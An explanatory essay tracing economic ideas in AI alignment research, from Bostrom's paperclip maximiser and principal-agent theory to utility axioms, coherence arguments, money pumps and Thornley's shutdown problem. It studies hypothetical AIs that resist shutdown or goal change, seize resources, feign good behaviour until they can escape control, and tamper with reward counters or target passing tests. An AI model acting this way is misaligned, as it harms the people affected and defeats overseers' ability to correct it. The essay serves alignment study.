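# How Economics Has Shaped AI Alignment and Safety Research

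## What is the paperclip maximiser, and which economic ideas bear on it?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves or affects want. Much of its vocabulary comes from economists, who had already spent decades studying how agents choose, how owners delegate to managers and why markets sometimes leave people worse off than they need to be. The field's best-known story, the paperclip maximiser, also has an economic setting. In it, a very capable AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys humanity in the course of making them.

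### The thought experiment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not want what humans want. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, like making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. It would do so even without a survival instinct, because an agent judges its options by its current goals, and an AI that wants paperclips would expect a different goal to lead to fewer of them. In Bostrom's example, the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories because "a well-meaning team of programmers" made a mistake in designing its goals.

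Bostrom returned to the example in a 2014 book on superintelligence, this time with an AI that manages production in a factory and has the final goal of maximising output. The AI improves itself and its technology because better algorithms and machines mean more paperclips. It also acquires matter and energy without limit, because it can use any of it to make paperclips or the plant that produces them. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, he explained that the AI might want to eliminate humans because they could switch it off, and might also want the atoms in their bodies. Self-improvement, resources and survival are instrumental goals, meaning that the AI pursues them only because they help with a further goal. The choice of paperclips therefore hardly matters. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, argued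 that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want the resources people depend on. Their example was a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics.

Bostrom's 2014 book argues that asking for fewer paperclips does not solve the problem. Suppose the goal is to make at least a million, and the AI has made them. It can never be certain that it has, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be faulty. If it values success at 1 and failure at 0, and puts the chance of success at 99.9999 per cent, then counting again or making another batch raises the expected value slightly. Nothing else has any value to it, so it carries on. Asking for exactly a million, or for anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000, has the same problem. The argument assumes that the AI always takes the option with the highest expected value and that its goal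 includes no penalty for large side effects. Bostrom allowed that an AI of some other kind might stop.

The story also assumes that the AI is far more powerful than anyone else. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and could block any attempt to interfere with it. An AI that had to deal with equals might do better by trading with them than by trying to conquer them.

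### What the story was for

The Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a website for alignment researchers, explains that making paperclips is a useful example of an AI's goal because it is unlikely and carries little emotional weight. Readers would blame the war if the machine were built to win wars, whereas the paperclip example leaves only the gap between what the machine pursues and what people value. Because of that gap, an AI that its designers built competently and without malice could still destroy humanity. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports Bostrom's view that the danger lies in a powerful, nonhuman agent without common sense, and not necessarily in evil motives.

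The same article blames "bad programming", which is compatible with a competent design because the programmers' error was in the goal they specified. The machinery that pursues the goal works perfectly in the story, so ordinary engineering improvements, such as fewer bugs or faster planning, would only bring the disaster sooner.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at reaching goals, can go with nearly any final goal. This is his reply to the objection, made by one reader in a comment under the publisher's interview, that no superhuman intelligence would adopt a goal as stupid as maximising paperclips. A superintelligent AI might fully understand that its makers never meant this, but it would not act differently unless it already aimed to do what they meant.

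### Aligned with what, and with whom?

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition of alignment requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. The same document observes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice much research uses a narrower definition: "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." The difference matters a good deal for current systems, though it would scarcely matter for Bostrom's AI, which has one explicit goal.

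What people "want" is ambiguous too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The paperclip maximiser follows its instructions exactly but meets none of the other targets.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, add a distinction from welfare economics between direct and social alignment. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer's recommendation system raises engagement on a social network, as he intended, but also raises political polarisation. He learns of this and changes nothing. His system is directly aligned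 but socially misaligned. The paperclip maximiser is neither directly nor socially aligned, because it kills its owner along with everyone else.

### A paperclip factory in an ordinary economy

Suppose a factory sells paperclips in boxes of a thousand, at £5 a box. Each box takes a kilogram of wire, which costs £2, and another £2 of labour and power. The manager cares only about the number of clips and has £4,000 a day to spend, so the factory can make at most 1,000 boxes a day, however extreme the manager's goal. Economists describe this as choice under a budget constraint. The manager chooses quantities x to maximise u(x), subject to p · x ≤ m, where p is the prices, m is the money available and u is a utility function, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers.

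Now a maker of hospital beds starts buying more steel, and the price of wire rises to £4. A box of paperclips now costs £6 to make, so the fanatic's £4,000 covers only 666 boxes. A manager who wanted profit would stop production, since every box now loses £1. Neither needs to know anything about hospital beds. Economists call prices signals because the higher price reflects what steel is worth to other people and changes what the factory does.

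Bostrom's AI is not constrained by a budget because it takes the wire instead of buying it. It is limited only by matter, energy and time, and it doesn't have to give up anything it values in exchange for resources that others need. Even an AI that did buy its resources could loosen its budget by earning more, and money is useful for almost any goal. A budget restrains a single-minded agent only while other people own most resources and can refuse to sell them.

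**Principal and agent.** The factory's owner has a manager run it. She is the principal, who delegates the task, and the manager is her agent, who carries it out and may have other aims or know more than she does. If she pays by the box, the manager may switch to thinner wire, and she may not notice until customers complain that the clips don't hold. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes AI alignment as the same type of problem, which arises when the mathematical objective developers give a system poorly or incompletely states what they want from it.

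Korinek and Balwit explain that economists usually take the agent's goals as given and ask which incentives will make the agent serve the principal anyway, whereas AI developers help shape the system's goals. Developers must work out what they want, convey it to the system and get the system to turn it into the right actions, and each step can go wrong. In his 2014 book, Bostrom identifies two principal-agent relationships in any project to build a superintelligence. The sponsor has to trust the programmers, and can use background checks and auditors. The programmers have to trust the machine, but good behaviour in a trial period is weak evidence that they can, because an AI that wanted to escape control would have every reason to behave well until it could escape.

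**Externality.** Suppose the factory rinses its wire in acid and empties the tanks into a river, which costs a laundry downstream £1.50 for every box. With wire back at £2, the factory makes £1 a box and carries on. The laundry's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision. A tax of £1.50 a box would make the factory take that loss into account. If a filter cost 75p a box, the factory would fit it, stop the damage, avoid the tax and still make 25p a box. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about AI, that the aim is to weigh the harm properly, which does not always mean reducing it to zero.

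AI agents have already caused externalities. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case in which one firm's AI agents imposed costs on another. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time. The harm to the paperclip maximiser's victims would also be an externality, but the usual remedy, a tax, would be harder to apply because it needs an authority strong enough to collect it.

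**Market failure and the first welfare theorem.** The river is also a case of market failure, in which free exchange leaves people worse off than some other feasible arrangement would. If the laundry paid the factory £1.25 for each box it did not make, both would be 25p better off. A single laundry might well strike that deal with the factory, but ten thousand households along the bank probably would not.

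The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which no such gains remain. Suppose everything people care about has a market and a price, no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices, everyone knows what they are buying, and people always want a little more of something. Then the outcome of competitive trade is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

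The proof is by contradiction. If a rearrangement feasible with the same resources made one person better off and nobody worse off, her new basket of goods would cost more than her income at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket would cost at least as much as their income, since a cheaper one that was just as good would have left them money for something better. Together, the new baskets would cost more than everyone's combined income. But that income already includes the profits of firms that chose their most profitable plans, so no feasible plan can be worth more, and the rearrangement is impossible. The proof fails for the river because clean water has no price and is therefore missing from the sum.

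Price changes can also hurt people, as when a new machine lowers wages. Under the theorem's ideal conditions, this moves income from some people to others without waste. Economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that such effects can make the outcome inefficient where information is imperfect or some markets are missing, as is the case nearly everywhere.

The theorem does not require sensible wants, so a buyer who spends all their money on paperclips satisfies its conditions. It does require people to trade instead of taking. The economist Joshua Gans argues that the usual models fail here because they assume everyone finds it advantageous to take part in a market, whereas a superintelligent AI could use power. He turns instead to the "jungle" model of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the strong take from the weak. Its equilibrium is also Pareto efficient.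 Pareto efficiency rules out waste but does not specify whose wants count, so a planet made entirely of paperclips is efficient too if the AI wants every one of them and giving anything back would leave it with fewer.

### Three claims about a failing economic system

People mean different things when they call the paperclip maximiser a story about economic failure. Some mean that the AI resembles a firm, or the market as a whole, in pursuing a single number at everyone else's expense. Rhizome's 2017 essay *Bostrom's Basilisk* calls the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and faults Bostrom for criticising the race to build AI without also criticising the economic system behind it. In 2003, Bostrom had distinguished corporations from such an AI, arguing that they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects.

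A narrower claim is that if an AI shops for a household or runs part of a company, and its goals differ from those of the people it acts for, the market responds to the AI's goals instead of theirs. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what happens to the first welfare theorem in that case. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models a firm whose AI agent diverts computing capacity to a task the owners never authorised.

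The remaining claim is that the market may reward AI companies for unsafe work, even if every AI so far has behaved well. A developer keeps the profit from moving fast, but other people bear part of the risk. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that there was no prospect of people stopping work on AI, because they have strong incentives to make small advances in many fields at once. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false, so each needs its own test.

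## How did utility theory become the standard model of an AI agent?

Bostrom's factory AI works out the expected value of each option and chooses the option with the highest. Economists had a precise account of when an agent behaves like that before anyone had built an AI system. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in their 1944 book on game theory and added the proof to the second edition in 1947.

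### The theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and an outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these axioms with fruit and chocolate.

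- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or likes them equally. It can be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but it can't have no view.
- Transitivity: if it likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, it likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate, however someone has weighted the coin.
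- Continuity: if it ranks apple above banana above chocolate, some weighting of a coin between apple and chocolate would make it indifferent between the toss and a banana.

An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. This means there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x), where L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities of outcome x. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility meets the four conditions.

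Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C, and is indifferent between B for sure and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then u(B) must be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Now offer the agent a fair coin toss between B and C. The independence axiom lets us replace B with the 70 per cent gamble, so the toss is equivalent to a 35 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. The agent would therefore give up the toss for a 40 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces to some chance of A and otherwise C, and that chance of A is the lottery's expected utility. The general proof uses the same method for any finite number of outcomes, with the best outcome as A and the worst as C.

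The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Utilities of 120, 90 and 20 describe the same agent, since 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. Replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the agent's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. For the same reason, we can't compare two agents by their raw utilities. An agent with a utility of 90 for a banana doesn't necessarily want it more than one with a utility of 0.7.

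People regularly break the independence axiom. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million removed from both options, so no utility function fits both answers. The theorem applies only to preferences that already obey the axioms, so it doesn't show whether a capable AI would have to obey them.

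### A sure billion or a chance of a trillion

The axioms do not determine the shape of the utility function. Suppose an AI's utility is linear in paperclips, so that each one adds as much as the last. It can stay in its factory and make a billion for certain, or attempt a takeover that has a 1 per cent chance of yielding a trillion and otherwise yields none. The takeover yields an expected 0.01 × 1 trillion = 10 billion paperclips, ten times as many as staying. The AI would attempt it at any chance of success above 0.1 per cent.

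An AI whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips would stay in the factory. A billion paperclips gives it a utility of about 31,600, while the takeover has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. This AI satisfies the axioms just as well and is more cautious, but it would still gamble if success meant more than ten trillion paperclips.

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used a curved utility function in 1738 to explain why people turn down some gambles with enormous expected winnings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) describes one such gamble, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of game adds another dollar to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite. An agent with linear utility would pay any finite sum to play, yet nobody would pay much.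 If utility is instead the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth only $4.

### The route into AI

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, like a roulette wheel's. A factory manager who wonders whether a shipment of wire will arrive on time has no known probability to use. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's choices among bets satisfy a longer list of axioms, they reveal its probabilities as well as its utilities. An agent that would rather win £100 if the wire is late than if it rains treats late wire as more likely than rain. The agent can act without objective odds and revise its beliefs by Bayes's rule as evidence arrives.

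In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to choose well over many steps. His method, dynamic programming, applies to a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Earlier history makes no further difference. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

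where r is the reward for taking action a, P gives the probabilities of each next state s′, and γ is a discount on the future.

Suppose a worn paperclip machine earns £4 an hour and a repaired one earns £10. A repair stops production for an hour and lasts for ever. With γ = 0.9, the repaired machine is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = £100. Running the worn machine for ever is worth £40, but repairing it is worth 0.9 × 100 = £90, so the agent gives up £4 now to repair it. Naudé notes that economists use the same method for problems such as managing stock. In AI it became the basis of reinforcement learning, in which an agent usually must learn the rewards and probabilities by trial and error. The model is convenient because every Markov decision process has at least one best policy, or rule for choosing actions, and dynamic programming can find it, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three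 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

However, the original four axioms only give a utility to each whole history, and Bellman's method needs a reward for each step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derived extra conditions under which utility can be calculated by adding up rewards, and Bowling and colleagues generalised them into a fifth axiom. It holds exactly when the utility of an experience t followed by a history h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward and γ(t) is the discount. The discount can depend on t, but t can't reverse the agent's preferences about what follows. Someone who prefers coffee to tea after cake but tea to coffee after soup breaks the axiom. A programmer can often avoid this problem by recording the last course as part of the state.

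The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues found that this holds for goals that satisfy all five axioms, and Abel and colleagues stress what designers give up by assuming it. Completeness requires designers to rank happiness against justice even if they think the two can't be compared. Continuity rules out a robot that puts safety strictly first, accepting no extra risk of injury, however small, for any amount of output. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for that kind of strict priority.

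Students learned the general idea of a rational agent from textbooks. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as an agent that does the right thing, which as a first approximation means whatever will make it most successful. A utility function can measure that success for almost any task. Earlier researchers had relied heavily on logic, which handles uncertainty badly. Maximising expected utility gave researchers a mathematical target that they could work backwards from when designing a program, and attempts to imitate human thought had no equally exact standard.

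The AI researcher Marcus Hutter argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be expressed as maximising some utility function. He defined an agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. His ideal agent, AIXI, uses Bellman's equations without knowing which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) credits von Neumann and Bellman with starting sequential decision theory, on which AIXI is partly based.

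Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it because no program can calculate K for every environment.

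Legg and Hutter used reward because they needed a way to tell any agent what to do, including one that doesn't understand language, much as a trainer uses treats with a dog. Their formula therefore measures both how well an agent understands its surroundings and whether it pursues reward. An agent with perfect understanding that cared only about paperclips could score badly wherever paperclips earned no reward.

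By 2015 the connection with economics was explicit. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic models, which they called *machina economicus*. They suggested that economists' theories of designing rules and incentives might suit AIs better than people, because AIs might come closer to the rationality those theories assume. Parkes told the engineering school at Harvard, his university, that AI and economics shared a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others. Naudé thinks expected utility confines AI to narrow applications, but still treats it as the foundation of both fields.

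### Simon's bounded rationality

The main rival to this ideal also came from economics. Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize in the subject and helped to found AI, argued in 1955 that economists should replace their all-knowing agent with one that has realistic information and computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* contrasts his proposal with the approach that Paul Samuelson and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms had brought to economics, which studied what people choose but left out how they reason their way to a choice. Simon believed this reasoning was what needed explaining.

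A person selling a house can't list every possible buyer and calculate the best time to sell. In Simon's account, she might satisfice, which means setting an acceptable price and taking the first offer that meets it. Bostrom's AI keeps recounting its million paperclips, whereas a satisficer would accept the first plan it found with, say, a 99 per cent chance of making a million, though that plan might not be harmless.

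Savage saw a related difficulty in his own theory. To comply with it fully, a person betting on a remote digit of π would need to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Later theorists tried to include such costs in the mathematics. In one version that Naudé describes, an agent starts with default probabilities p₀ of choosing each option and shifts to new ones, p, but the size of the shift is limited to B, so that Σ p log(p/p₀) ≤ B. With two options and an even default, choosing the better one every time takes one bit of processing. An agent limited to half a bit can choose it about 89 per cent of the time.

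Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook, proposed a different target, which he called bounded optimality. A real machine has finite speed and memory, so it can run only a finite set of programs. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, argued that designers should aim for the program that does best on that machine in the environments where they intend to use it. The designer still tries to do as well as possible, but by choosing the best program, which may well use rough shortcuts.

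Simon's criticism also applies to current AI systems, because they run on finite hardware and users pay for their computing time. Expected utility can still describe the ideal choice, but it is a much less reliable guide to what a particular system will choose.

### Utility, reward, loss and goal

Hutter could define utility as a sum of rewards because AIXI's formula contains that sum. Other researchers have extended this equating of utility with reward to agents in general. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, uses the phrase "utility (or, reward) function" and states that it is safe to assume an intelligent entity always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Naudé lists reward functions and loss functions among AI's equivalents of utility functions. These functions all assign numbers to something, but they are different objects in a system that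 learns through training.

Suppose a company trains an AI to fix software, with a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is the reward function. The company wrote it, and it reflects the company's preferences, however imperfectly.

The training loss is a number that the training procedure lowers by adjusting the AI's internal settings. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that the loss for this stage is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a word given a one-in-two chance adds 1 to the total before averaging, and a word given a one-in-eight chance adds 3. Later training to fix software can use a different loss, which falls as rewarded repairs become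 more likely.

A trained system's goal, if it has one, is whatever guides its choices. The goal might be to produce working software, or only to pass tests. A system with either goal would earn the same reward as long as the tests caught every fault.

An economist's utility function summarizes choices. To find one, a researcher would offer the finished AI system many pairs of options, check whether its answers satisfied the axioms, and fit numbers to those answers. The numbers could predict similar choices well even if the system didn't store or calculate anything like them.

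Confusing reward with an agent's goal leads people to conclude wrongly that any AI trained on rewards will want to seize control of its reward signal, and that a perfect reward function would guarantee a safe AI. Levine points out that trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their goal, especially when they face situations unlike those in training. He cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that, during training, always lay at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

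In the first stage of training, a language model predicts text that people have already written and that it can't change. Better predictions lower its loss, but it isn't rewarded for making the text easier to predict. Someone who mistook the loss for a goal might expect the model to make the world more predictable, perhaps by steering people towards dull conversations. The model might still acquire such an aim, but the loss alone is not evidence that it has.

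A utility function fitted to behaviour can also mislead anyone who takes it for an inner goal. Suppose two people carry umbrellas. One thinks rain has a 50 per cent chance and would pay £4 to stay dry. The other puts the chance at 10 per cent but would pay £20. Both therefore expect a £2 benefit from the umbrella, which outweighs the £1 nuisance of carrying it. If a reliable forecast puts the chance at 10 per cent, the first person leaves the umbrella at home and the second still takes it. Levine notes that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals, so we can't always tell from choices alone which combination an agent has.

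If a company trained an AI by rewarding it for each paperclip that a counter recorded, the AI might end up pursuing either paperclips or a higher count. An AI with either goal would earn the same rewards until it had a chance to tamper with the counter.

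## Must a capable AI maximise expected utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only agents whose preferences already obey the axioms. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would come to obey the axioms. He also argued that nearly all such systems would protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it.

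### From self-improvement to a utility function

Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example when he presented the paper in a 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If the robot can change its own software, a better algorithm would help it in every later game, but a change that accidentally altered its goal would do harm for just as long. The robot will therefore study itself before it changes anything, and state its goal clearly so that later versions pursue it too.

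A robot meant to play both chess and draughts needs a way to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function provides one. Omohundro argued that the weights have to be consistent, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Rivals in a market have an incentive to exploit such weaknesses, but they exploit only the ones they come across. An AI that could inspect its own program could look for every possible weakness and would remove those worth the effort of fixing, so it would end up behaving like the rational agent of economic theory.

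The AI would also protect its utility function, as Bostrom's AI resists any change to its goal. Omohundro allowed for some odd exceptions, such as an AI that might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals so that they believed its threats. Like the paperclip maximiser, the chess robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and would want more matter and energy.

These last two conclusions don't require perfect consistency. A robot with inconsistent preferences about chess and draughts can still work out that it can't play either game if someone unplugs it. Omohundro needed the claim about wasted resources to show that the robot would become a maximiser, which always wants more resources.

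In 2012 Bostrom coined the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals will probably share many instrumental goals. Yudkowsky and others developed the claim about waste into what alignment researchers call coherence arguments.

### Money pumps

Suppose a paperclip factory gives an AI £100 and lets it choose a wire supplier. The AI prefers Ashby to Brook, Brook to Carr and Carr to Ashby, and would pay a £1 fee to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with Carr, then pays £1 to switch to Brook, £1 to switch to Ashby and £1 to switch back to Carr. It now has £97 and the contract it started with. After 33 such rounds, it has £1 left and the same contract. No utility function fits these preferences, because Carr would need a higher utility than itself.

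In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) told a similar story about pizza toppings. He called the loop a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the first contract) does strictly better.

He applied the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life when the same money could buy ten dialysis machines that save three lives each, switching would save 29 more people. An administrator who has no such gains left to make must act as if each life had a consistent price, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. The administrator doesn't need to have a price in mind or care about money at all.

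Yudkowsky also built a money pump for people who break the independence axiom, as in Allais's example. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The agent gets to play only if it wins a coin toss. It then receives the certain $1 million if a switch is set to A, or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million if the switch is set to B. Before the toss, A offers a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so the agent pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If it wins the toss, it prefers the certain $1 million again and pays another penny to move the switch back.

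However, the agent could avoid this without changing its preferences by deciding before the toss to leave the switch at B and sticking to that plan. It would then have paid one penny for the gamble it preferred. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues more generally that an agent can drop the independence axiom without becoming exploitable.

Yudkowsky described his examples as intuitive arguments for theorems that he didn't prove. He concluded, fairly cautiously, that expected utility is the obvious default model of an advanced AI, at least until someone sees it making circular choices.

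### Any behaviour maximises something

The wire buyer's loop is wasteful only if the AI cares about wire and money and doesn't enjoy switching. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that we can always find a utility function that makes an agent's behaviour optimal, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains. For example, we could give a utility of 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. Even a robot that lies twitching on the floor maximises some such function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares such an agent to a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home, but doesn't feel cheated.

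If we know only that an AI maximises expected utility, we can't predict anything about what it will do. Economists get predictions from the theory by also assuming that people care about things like goods, money and leisure.

Katja Grace, the 2021 page's main author, accepted Shah's logic but thought it would matter less in practice. She argued that an AI with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things, such as money or clicks. If it then removes its inconsistencies, it is much more likely to get better at making money than to adopt twitching as a goal. She compared an inconsistent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans and wastes much of its effort reversing earlier decisions.

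### Preferences with gaps

Writers on AI safety had cited several theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that none proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are sure to lose, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

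Thornley thought completeness was the weak point. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a gap in her preferences, so they are incomplete. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory for incomplete preferences in 1962.

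The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended completeness with a money pump in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose an agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of these. If it starts with the egg and the dollar, it might swap both for the album, and might then swap the album for the egg alone. It would have given up a dollar for nothing.

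The wire buyer's preferences force it to trade round the loop, but this agent could refuse either swap. Thornley therefore proposed that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent keeps B. An agent that follows this rule is immune to every money pump for completeness.

The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

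Sami Petersen formalised this defence in the same year. He also found conditions under which following such a rule through many choices would not, in effect, fill in the gaps in an agent's preferences.

Gustafsson argues that it is irrational for your preference between two options to depend on what happened in the past. Thornley replies that we want to know what an AI will do, and an AI can make a plan and stick to it even if doing so is irrational. The money pump may therefore show something about ideal rationality without showing how a machine will behave. But the rule requires memory, so an AI that kept no record of the options it had refused could still lose the dollar. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences.

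One commenter replied that coherence theorems plainly exist, and offered a small one. If an agent puts a price on every move between possible worlds, and no series of moves can return it to its starting point with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The commenter agreed that the theorem assumes completeness and that coherence alone can't establish the danger from AI. Their main remaining disagreement was whether leaving completeness out of informal summaries was a serious mistake.

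Savage's axioms don't rule out dominated choices either. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* proves that they conflict with strict dominance when the world can be in infinitely many states. For example, one bet could beat another in every state on an endless list, by a margin that shrinks towards zero. If no single state has positive probability, the two bets can have the same expected utility.

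### How strong is the pressure?

The weaker claim that losses give an AI some reason to become more consistent survives these objections. According to AI Impacts, this reason has an effect only if the AI notices the inconsistency, expects losses large enough to matter to it, wants to avoid them and can alter its own preferences.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) also concluded that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails. Avoiding exploitation has drawbacks as well as benefits, and an AI might reasonably tolerate a weakness that nobody is likely to exploit. Suppose our wire buyer has 1,000 suppliers to choose from. There are 499,500 pairs, so comparing them all at a penny each would cost £4,995. If its inconsistencies lose it £3 a week, the comparisons would take 32 years to pay for themselves.

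An AI could also try to fix inconsistent preferences and fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an AI that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to match pears, but its preferences are still circular.

Grace thinks the market may not favour maximisers. Companies want an AI that can work out how to achieve a given objective, but they don't want unforeseen side effects, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways. If maximisers are hard to use safely, buyers may prefer systems that pursue a goal without seizing every opportunity to advance it. Grace adds that companies would probably still choose systems that are more goal-directed than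 is best for society, because other people would bear some of the harm.

### An AI that doesn't mind when it stops

The argument about completeness has a practical use in designing AIs that can be shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues goals well. He proves three theorems that show why this is hard. Under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. And the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

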